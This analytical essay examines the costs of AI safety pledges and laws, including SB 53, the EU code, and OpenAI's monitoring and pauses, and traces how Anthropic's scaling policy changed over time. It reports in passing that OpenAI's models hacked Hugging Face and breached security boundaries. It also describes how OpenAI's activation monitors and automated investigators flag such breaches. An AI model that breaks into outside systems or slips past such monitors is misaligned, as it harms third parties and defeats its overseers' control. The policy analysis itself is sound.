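SB 53, the bill that became California's frontier AI law, provides a test of all three explanations. In September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to support the bill, according to KQED. Anthropic (2025) said the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy and its published reports on new models, and added that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches "while vigorously competing at the frontier".

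This is a good argument from knowledge, because it rests on named companies that do roughly what the bill requires and are still in business. The content of a rule also affects who likes it. Anthropic praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure, in contrast to the technical mandates in the previous year's bill, which the governor had vetoed. Lawmakers had also softened SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed the incidents that companies must report, and kept their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

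Anthropic also made a competitive argument, that without a law developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure work, whereas SB 53 would create "a level playing field". The two arguments are slightly in tension, because if the leading companies all comply already, the law raises nobody's costs and does little to even out competition. They are consistent if the main fear is that a competitor will stop complying later. The law would then protect Anthropic from being undercut and give the public the same disclosures.

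There is less evidence here of a plan to crush small competitors, because the law exempts startups and smaller companies and Anthropic welcomed the exemption. If Anthropic hoped to burden any rivals, they would have to be large ones.

OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* reported that two technology industry groups, CTA and Chamber for Progress, were lobbying against the bill. OpenAI took a middle course, asking California in August 2025 to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Companies that already meet one standard naturally prefer it to a new one.

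Less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was also the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with the law. One would expect this of a company with little to change, though a company that had simply worked harder could have done it too. Anthropic's support for SB 53 also doesn't show how it would respond to a more demanding rule, and its view of some stricter safeguards has changed.

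### Who signed the European code

The EU code that OpenAI mentioned is a useful comparison because companies had less control over its terms. Independent experts wrote it after consulting about a thousand participants, including the developers. It is only partly voluntary, since the EU's AI Act already imposes duties on these companies and the code is an optional way to show they meet them. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most powerful models.

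If companies sign what they already do, a text written mainly by others should divide them more, and it did.

| Company | Response in 2025 | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed all three chapters | The code advanced transparency and safety principles that the company had long supported |
| Google | Signed all three chapters | It hoped that the code would help Europeans get access to good AI tools, but feared that it would slow innovation and expose trade secrets |
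| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | It supported work on AI safety, but thought the rest would harm innovation and the copyright terms went too far |
| Meta | Refused | The code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act |

OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere also signed. Many of the other early signatories were small firms whose models were far too weak for the safety chapter to apply, so they could sign without paying for its most expensive terms.

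Anthropic's and Meta's responses fit the idea that companies judge a pledge's terms by how much they would have to change to meet them. Anthropic already published a safety framework and kept its weights private. Meta had built much of its AI strategy on giving its weights away, which makes it harder to monitor a model or fix it after release. But Meta's stated objections were legal, and they may have been sincere.

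Google doesn't fit the theory well because it signed while complaining about the likely costs. It had a reason to sign that had little to do with its existing practice, because the European Commission had offered signatories a simpler way to show compliance and told other companies to expect more questions. Signing for that reason doesn't show that a company thinks the terms are reasonable. Mistral's chief executive had joined other European business leaders that July in asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years.

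### What smaller developers object to

If leading companies shape the rules around themselves, we would expect smaller developers to complain, and in 2026 some did. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules that five large developers have called for. It also notes pushback from competitors, linking to a post by Cohere about who gets to define the rules for AI. Cohere is a Canadian developer much smaller than OpenAI or Google. Its co-founder Nick Frosst was blunter that year, warning that AI would become "another piece of tech oligarchy control" unless the people who use it control it (quoted in BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*).

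These objections are about power more than compliance costs. Frosst was defending open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google signed the same open letter supporting them, so the dispute isn't simply between large companies and small ones. Cohere had also signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges. Its complaint shows that at least one smaller developer distrusts the companies that want to write the rules, but not that the rules cost Cohere more.

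Parts of the large developers' proposals fit their interests. Google suggests annual audits that would at first check whether a company had followed its own stated process. Meta rejects government review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. But Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. No pledge that Anthropic has signed gives anyone that power over its models, so this proposal goes beyond its existing practice.

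### A survey from 2023

The closest thing to a direct comparison of company staff and outsiders dates from just before the White House pledge. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts whether companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks) should adopt each of 50 practices. They invited 92 people and 51 replied, including 25 from the companies, 13 from universities and 13 from civil society. Respondents rated each practice on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

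| Practice | Company staff | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 50 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let other AI companies scrutinise their work | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify a government body before releasing a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify affected parties before releasing a powerful model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

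Company staff were the most enthusiastic group overall. This is to be expected if people approve of what their employer already does, because the researchers drew part of the list from the companies' current and planned practices. Staff were less supportive than others of telling governments before a release, and of pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (1.4, compared with 1.9 for everyone else), both of which could restrict the company's freedom. But they were more supportive than outsiders of scrutiny from rivals and access for researchers, which could also be uncomfortable for an employer.

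The survey is limited evidence. None of the differences on individual practices was statistically significant. The overall difference was significant, but the test pooled all the ratings and counted one person's answers as many separate observations, so the result looks more certain than it is. Schuett and colleagues chose respondents for their expertise in safety and governance, so the company staff were probably more sympathetic to such measures than their coworkers who set budgets. The statements were also abstract and didn't mention what the practices would cost, which Schuett and colleagues suspect raised agreement. They didn't ask people to explain their answers.

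No published study appears to have asked signatories and non-signatories to judge the same pledge. A good study would start with independent experts measuring how far each company is from meeting the terms. Staff who handle budgets as well as safety would then estimate the cost and say whether the terms are reasonable. There are too few frontier developers for reliable statistics, so the researchers would also need an experiment. They could show managers from many technology firms the same pledge, telling a random half that their company already complies and the other half that it doesn't.

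Such a study could help distinguish between the three explanations. If compliers' approval comes from knowledge, their cost estimates should be closer to what companies later spend. If it comes from self-serving judgement, the managers' opinions should depend on the role they happened to be given, and the gap should shrink when they first list the arguments against their own view. If it comes from competitive advantage, support should rise when managers learn that the pledge would cost their rivals more.

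### Why write down what companies already do

A pledge that matches current practice can still be worth having. Schuett and colleagues describe how practice can become law: companies try different measures, the best ones become common, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators make them binding. Writing down what careful companies do helps this process. A California State Senate press release for SB 53 cited voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

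Putting a commitment in writing also makes it easier to see when a company retreats from it. Outsiders may never find out that a developer has quietly halved its testing, but if it has published what it tests, they can compare one year's text with the next, as Zhu did with the companies' safety frameworks. The pledge adds no cost on the day of signing, but it can become expensive if competition later tempts the company to cut back and the pledge stops it.

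Companies that lag behind also benefit, because they can copy what the leading companies publish, and their customers, investors and staff can ask why they fall short. These benefits depend on precise wording. If companies promise to test each new model for specified dangers and publish their methods, a newcomer can follow those methods. The 2023 promise to guard unreleased weights offers no such guidance, because it holds each company only to its own existing standard.

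## How companies, governments and critics estimate the cost

People who agree on what a pledge requires can still estimate very different costs. Suppose a company promises to let outside experts test each year's new model for a month before release (all the numbers here are invented). The testing costs $20 million a year, half of which the company would have spent anyway, and the delay could lose it $100 million a year in sales. An opponent of the pledge counts all of this, assumes the annual costs stay the same, and arrives at $600 million over five years. A supporter counts only the $10 million of new testing, assumes customers will wait for the model, and expects testing to get 20% cheaper every year as the testers gain practice, for a five-year total of about $34 million.

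Either estimate could be closer to the truth. Some customers wait, and others leave for good. Testers can reuse existing tests, but a more capable model usually needs new ones.

Opponents and supporters also have reasons to prefer their own estimates. Companies benefit from a high estimate when they are fighting a proposed rule or want credit for a sacrifice. A low estimate helps critics who want stricter rules, officials defending rules they proposed, and companies reassuring investors. These incentives don't make an estimate wrong, but they are a good reason to ask what it includes. Within a few months in 2026, OpenAI had both an incentive to make the cost look high and an incentive to make it look low.

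### OpenAI's 20%

The most specific figure from 2026 is for monitoring. In August, a few weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a stricter system for monitoring models during research and training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and says it varies a lot by type of work.

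The system first runs simple detectors on the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more compute to examine what the model did. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff get an urgent alert and are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A run that sets off more alarms presumably costs more to monitor.

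The 20% applies only to the work being monitored, not to OpenAI's whole compute budget. In August, that work was training by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and evaluations in which the company's stronger models use tools, plus all other tool use by its newest model, Astra. Within a training run, the 20% applies only to inference, when the model attempts tasks, and not to the later step in which the company's software adjusts the weights according to how well the model did. If inference takes up 60% of a run's compute (a hypothetical share), monitoring adds 12% to the total.

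Press accounts left out some of this detail. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described a 20% burden on "aspects of training", while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, applied the figure to the compute cost of whatever the system covers. Constantin also reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for the monitoring, so the company bears the cost itself, at least until it next sets its prices.

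The baseline is also unclear. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The 20% seems to be the full cost of monitoring everything now covered, not the increase over earlier spending. A company whose models had just broken into another company's systems would also have tightened its monitoring without a public promise. The added cost of a pledge to monitor would then be less than 20%, possibly much less.

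However, the figure leaves out some large expenses. OpenAI also had to rebuild parts of its research systems to isolate them from the internet, and it kept many experiments on hold until they met the new standard. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give an amount. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the hack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $15 million in about five hours.

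The 20% figure is the compute used by the monitors divided by the compute they monitor. Outsiders can't check it because OpenAI hasn't published the underlying compute records, but an auditor with access to those records could. That makes the figure more useful than anything the company has said about the cost of pausing.

### What did the pause cost?

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for the second time in three months. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for leading developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. They wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

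OpenAI gave no figure for the cost of pausing. Its remark supports its argument that developers need shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. If companies lost nothing by pausing, each could do it alone, and shared rules would matter much less. OpenAI therefore had a reason to stress the cost, although a company that stops its most advanced research while its rivals continue very likely loses something.

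OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had sounded much calmer a few days before the pause began. According to *OpenAI首席财务官安抚市场* ("OpenAI's CFO reassures the market"), a 2026 report by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, she was not worried about frontier development slowing down and said AI would keep advancing elsewhere even if OpenAI stopped. She also said OpenAI had plenty of cash and would choose its next steps based on return on investment. Fears about AI had just pushed down technology shares, and OpenAI was preparing to go public.

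Friar's remarks leave open how much a slowdown would hurt the business, though people sometimes take them to mean it would hardly hurt at all. A company with enough cash can lose a billion dollars without its finance chief worrying much. She was also talking about a slowdown in general, before anyone knew how long the September pause would last.

By December, Friar was presenting restraint as more like an investment. CFi's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026) reports her saying that investors' two main concerns were trust and ways of making money, and that OpenAI would hold back a model that was too powerful and not yet ready. If customers and governments reward that, the company recovers some of what it loses by waiting. Altman and Brockman could then be right about the loss and Friar right that it is manageable, but neither claim includes a figure that outsiders could test.

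Outsiders can calculate an upper limit on the spending that a pause wastes. Liu reports an operating loss of $12.3 billion for the second quarter, which together with the $6.7 billion in revenue implies that OpenAI was spending about $19 billion a quarter, or $209 million a day. If all spending over two weeks had been wasted, the total would have been $2.9 billion. The real figure must be far lower, because the two-week pause in August stopped only reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the September pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service for outside developers.

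This ceiling doesn't cover lost sales, which are probably the larger part of a competitive cost and are much harder to estimate. Altman said in August, according to Liu, that the first pause would affect later releases, not the next one. The loss would therefore show up months later, when it would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that had happened to the business.

For example, OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than in September and almost a fifth below its own forecast, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026), a digest of press reports. Blaming the pauses for the entire shortfall would put their cost at about $1 billion a month. But the same reports point to a disappointing launch of GPT-6.2, customers who were slow to spend more, and competition from Anthropic.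 OpenAI had also held back an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems said in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). That delay may well have lost OpenAI sales, but it may also have prevented a worse launch.

Sceptics quoted by Liu raised a different problem with the baseline. Outsiders can't tell a pause for safety from a pause because training is going badly. If OpenAI would have had to stop and fix a run anyway, stopping it for safety cost very little. No public evidence suggests that this happened or rules it out.

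### Scarce compute

OpenAI was short of compute at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to protect capacity for existing ones. Commentators noted that a slowdown might therefore have been convenient for OpenAI.

When processors are scarce, monitoring costs more, but pausing training costs less because the idle processors can do other work. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it moved any of its paused training capacity to ChatGPT. If it did, the resulting revenue offset some of the cost of the pause.

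The estimate also depends on how the company values its processors. Zhao's *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？* reports that Friar said in a September podcast that computing equipment OpenAI had bought a year earlier would now sell for three to five times what it had paid. She was defending the company's enormous spending, so this may be a flattering example. But if she was right, equipment bought for $100 million and used for monitoring would have a market value of $300 million to $500 million. Accountants would normally use the purchase price and economists the market price.

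The same problem arises with staff. Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after its own incidents. Their salaries were already in the budget, so the move may not have increased the payroll. Anthropic gave up whatever those engineers would otherwise have built, which no accounting system records.

### How past forecasts turned out

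Laws and regulations have a longer record than AI pledges, so researchers can compare the costs officials expected with the costs that followed. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the two for 28 rules, most of them from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. A forecast counted as accurate if it was within 25% of the later figure. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only three.

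This seems to show that regulation is usually cheaper than people fear, but the explanation is less encouraging. A rule's total cost is the cost per unit of improvement (a ton of pollution removed, for example) multiplied by the number of units:

> Total cost = cost per unit × units achieved

For the two agencies' rules, the forecasts of unit cost were often accurate, and the rest were too low about as often as too high. The forecasts of total cost were too high largely because the rules achieved less than planned. Some companies didn't comply, and in other cases the agency had misjudged how much pollution or danger already existed.

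Suppose officials expect 1,000 factories to install a $1 million filter, for a total of $1 billion. Only 600 do so, at $1 million each, for a total of $600 million. The forecast was much too high because fewer factories installed filters, not because anyone found a cheaper way to clean the air. Harrington and colleagues point out that the forecasts of such rules' benefits were therefore probably too high as well. The same could easily happen with a voluntary pledge. If it costs less than its signatories predicted, they may have become more efficient, or they may have done less than they promised.

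But when rules used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, and let companies choose their own methods, officials consistently overestimated the unit cost as well, often because they had not foreseen new technology.

The sample is small and includes only rules that somebody had studied afterwards. The forecasts also came from regulators, so the paper is little evidence of how accurate industry's own predictions are. A later review by the US Office of Management and Budget, *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), covered 47 rules and found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs. Agencies had overestimated the costs of 16 rules and underestimated those of 12. They had overestimated the benefits of 19 and underestimated those of only two.

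### The price of a ton of sulphur dioxide

The most famous overestimate was of the cost of reducing acid rain. In 1990 Congress required American power stations to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions to roughly half the 1980 level. The law gave them a limited number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and let them trade. A station that could cut its emissions cheaply would sell its spare allowances to one that couldn't, so the price of an allowance roughly measured the cost of removing one more ton.

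Before trading began, industry forecasts of the allowance price ran as high as $1,500 a ton, and the EPA expected about $500 to $750. At the first official auction, in 1993, allowances sold for as little as $131. By the 1996 auction the price was below $70.

Much of the explanation had nothing to do with the law. Deregulation had made American railways cheaper, which allowed Midwestern power stations to burn low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. Ellerman and Montero (1998), in *The Declining Trend in Sulfur Dioxide Emissions*, found that this was the main reason emissions had fallen even before the programme started, so the forecasters had in effect used the wrong baseline. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a power station's exhaust, also became cheaper and more reliable. Some companies had believed the high forecasts and ordered scrubbers early, which left them with spare allowances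 and pushed the price down further.

Trading doesn't fully explain the low price, though. In *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000) estimated that companies missed most of the possible savings from trading in the first two years. The price also understated what some companies had spent, because a power station with an expensive new scrubber might have paid several times the market price for each ton it removed. Many of the high forecasts were for the stricter limits that began in 2000, so comparing them with 1990s prices is a little unfair. At the end of 2005, when the EPA was planning much tighter limits, the price briefly rose above $1,500. A few years later, after further rule changes, allowances were almost worthless.

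AI safety could also get cheaper in ways nobody has predicted, especially if companies are free to choose their methods. Automated testing is an obvious candidate. But unlike sulphur dioxide, which stays the same from year to year, each new model can be dangerous in new ways, so companies may spend the savings on dealing with new dangers. AI safety also has no market that publishes a daily price, so any errors in the forecasts will take longer to discover.

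### The fight over the EU AI Act

In the best-known dispute about the cost of an AI law, two estimates that started from the same data ended up far apart. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it relied on a study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The study estimated how many hours a company would need to meet each of the Act's main requirements, such as documentation and human oversight, and multiplied those hours by typical wages. For a high-risk AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, compliance came to about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

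In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from technology companies, published Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* Mueller calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. A small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 to use one high-risk system, cutting its profit by 40%.

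Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had helped write the supporting study, replied that September in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had applied the 17% far too widely. It was meant only for high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of the total, and only for companies that weren't yet doing any of what the Act required. Most of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system, a set of procedures for keeping products up to standard. Many companies already have one, and a company can use the same system for all its products.

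These corrections greatly lower the estimate. If high-risk systems account for 10% of AI spending, a 17% surcharge on those systems adds 1.7% to total AI spending. If companies already do half of what the Act requires, the increase is less than 1%.

CEPS has the better argument on coverage and the baseline, but Mueller had a point about small firms, which are less likely to have a quality management system and can't spread its cost over many products. The study also didn't estimate the cost of products that companies might abandon because they weren't sure which rules applied. CEPS was defending its own work, which the Commission had paid for. Neither side could cite actual compliance costs, because in 2021 nobody had yet complied with the Act.

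### Estimates since 2025

More recent figures are incomplete. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying several digital laws and postponing parts of the AI Act, which it estimated would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That total also covers changes to the rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, so it is a poor guide to the AI Act's costs alone. The Commission's incentive had also changed since 2021, when it had a reason to make the burden of its new law look light. By 2025, a heavier burden made its reforms look more valuable.

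The California legislature's fiscal committees looked mainly at what SB 53 would cost the state, as is their job. No official estimate of the law's cost to developers appears to exist. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law for frontier developers, has an unofficial estimate. For *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, asked several AI models to estimate the work involved. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a company's first year.

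At an assumed $200 an hour, the paperwork would cost $214,000 to $562,000. The legislation was aimed at developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, so they could easily afford it. Language models' guesses are weak evidence, and actual legal bills will be better. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds to match the cost of serious monitoring. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring $1 billion worth of inference costs $200 million. The estimate also excludes the sales a developer loses if it decides a model is too dangerous to release.

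| Who | Estimate | Baseline or coverage | Likely incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20% of the inference compute being monitored | Apparently no monitoring of that work | Mixed: to show that it took the hack seriously, and that it could afford the response |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | "A real competitive cost", with no figure | Not stated, presumably no pause | Credit for restraint, and support for shared rules |
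| Friar, September 2026 | Not worried, with no figure | Not stated | To reassure investors |
| Experts cited by Fortune, August 2026 | $4 million to $15 million | Compute for investigating the hack only | None obvious |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | €31 billion over five years | Nearly all AI spending, with no existing compliance | To oppose the AI Act |
| CEPS, 2021 | 17% of the cost of a high-risk system | A company that does none of what the Act requires | To defend a study that the Commission paid for |
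| European Commission, 2025 | Savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 | Existing digital rules left unchanged | To promote its reforms |
| Rinehart, 2025 | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | Work needed to comply with the RAISE Act | To show that AI laws have a price |

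## What companies do when a pledge becomes expensive

A company usually keeps an expensive promise for as long as the deterrents to breaking it, such as losing customers and staff, legal trouble or its leaders' reluctance to act against their own values, outweigh the expense. A promise is in danger when it becomes more expensive to keep or when those deterrents weaken.

Companies can also avoid a pledge without breaking it, by using an escape clause, reading a vague term in their own favor, or rewriting the pledge before it comes due. A company that cares only about money will keep a pledge only if doing so costs less than every way out. In a hypothetical case where keeping the pledge would cost $500 million, openly breaking it $800 million, and rewriting it a year early $100 million, such a company would rewrite it.

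Even when a company does what it pledged despite the expense, it may not be acting because of the pledge. For example, a developer that stops a training run after a security failure might have stopped it without the pledge.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis Williams and Freund wrote for the research institute GovAI, it was the first safety framework of its kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones.

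The policy consisted mainly of conditional commitments. Anthropic described levels of capability that would make a model more dangerous, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. For each level, it set out the safeguards the model would need, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until they were.

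Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open because it didn't yet know what such models would need. The most expensive part of the promise was therefore the vaguest, and in 2023 it seemed a long way off.

A footnote in the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0 made this exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer, not only a reckless one, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

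| Version | Date | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Pause, unless a rival passes the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, but Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
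| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, with a revised threshold for AI that automates AI research |

The promise had real effects before Anthropic gave it up. In May 2025 the company could no longer rule out that its newest models would help people make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that check users' messages and the model's replies and block dangerous material. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0, believes the company would not have made its models this hard to misuse without something like the RSP. Many departments had to cooperate, including some with other priorities, and staff had to deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth so much effort. His account is some of the best evidence that a safety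 pledge has made a company do work it would not otherwise have done, since he saw the work from inside and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how inconvenient it was.

Anthropic also adjusted the rules when they became inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) lists several small lapses from the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The next version allowed six months between rounds instead of three, because the company had found that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the security standard to stop covering theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level was many people misusing an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. Both changes may have been sensible, but each came at a convenient time for Anthropic and made the policy easier to keep.

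### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its commitment to pause whenever it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level. It also divided its safeguards into those it planned to maintain whatever anyone else did and a more ambitious set it recommended to the whole industry. The first set includes the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic already had. The second includes security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, which Anthropic had previously treated as its own obligation.

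Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to introduce ASL-3 safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but that it might not be able to do the same with stricter safeguards, some of which might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report that judged the highest level of security for model weights to be "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. The costs of ASL-3 looked reasonable by then partly because Anthropic had already spent years working towards it.

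Anthropic gave two other reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. By the time such trials finished, stronger models were available. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. It had expected that a company reaching a dangerous threshold could persuade others to act, but it now thought this was unlikely because the evidence was ambiguous and the political climate was hostile to regulation.

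The company says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That is a fair point in its favour, because a quiet redefinition would have attracted much less criticism than an announcement that the promise had changed.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that it would grade itself on. The goals are explicitly not hard commitments, though Anthropic has met some of them early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic planned to build an automated system by January 2027 that found at least as many ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bounty programme combined. It finished in October 2026. The company had chosen a goal that it was moderately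 confident of reaching, so this success is weak evidence of how it would treat a goal that threatened its business.

### Karnofsky's defence and its critics

Karnofsky argues that the old promise was a mistake from the start, not a good rule that Anthropic found too expensive. In his view, a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of harm to the business, because rules that hurt a lot and achieve little will provoke a backlash. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next major thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the company's model weights against governments by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

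He also thinks the promise made Anthropic less honest with itself. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered enormous costs, so staff had an incentive to conclude that it hadn't. Without the promise, he argues, the company can describe the risks more candidly. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some circumstances, but doesn't believe anyone can define them well enough in advance to promise it. He expects that a lone pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors.

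His argument about incentives is persuasive, but it applies to almost any conditional commitment that would be expensive to carry out. If companies should drop promises that tempt them to deny that the condition has been met, they will be left with only the promises that cost little to keep. They could instead let someone else decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky says he never expected the RSP to bring about a voluntary pause, and that escape clauses were always part of the idea. Critics reply that other employees told them something different. One recalls staff saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it. Others say that people chose jobs and supported the company partly on that understanding. Karnofsky has asked for specifics about who promised what, though he regrets that the original policy gave such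 a strong impression that Anthropic was committing to act alone. Williams and Freund largely side with the critics, saying that many people thought the promise was binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

Anthropic had said from the beginning that it would revise the policy. But readers could reasonably have expected it to revise the tests and safeguards, not the promise to stop. If a company can remove a promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, it has only told people what it currently intends to do. Anthropic also benefited for more than two years from the belief that the promise would stay in place, as it recruited staff and presented itself as the careful developer.

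Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They worry that it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They think the company had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third. They also suggest promises Anthropic could have added that would have been easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. Neither would have slowed Anthropic down much, so its argument about rivals doesn't explain why it left them out.

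### Nine months later

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. The changes gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. They also require only that at least 200 employees see the complete reports, rather than all staff with ordinary clearance. None of the revisions restored the promise to pause. Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

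Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes two situations in which the company would delay development. Both involve models that cross its threshold for automated research, which means roughly that AI could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost or has helped double the pace of progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would delay as needed until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risks were contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it would delay as needed to match their precautions.

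Neither promise applies to a close race in which some competitors are careless or secretive, which is roughly the situation Anthropic says it is in. The company does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Within nine months, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that the company based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen current models do. The day before it told investors this, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that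 catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

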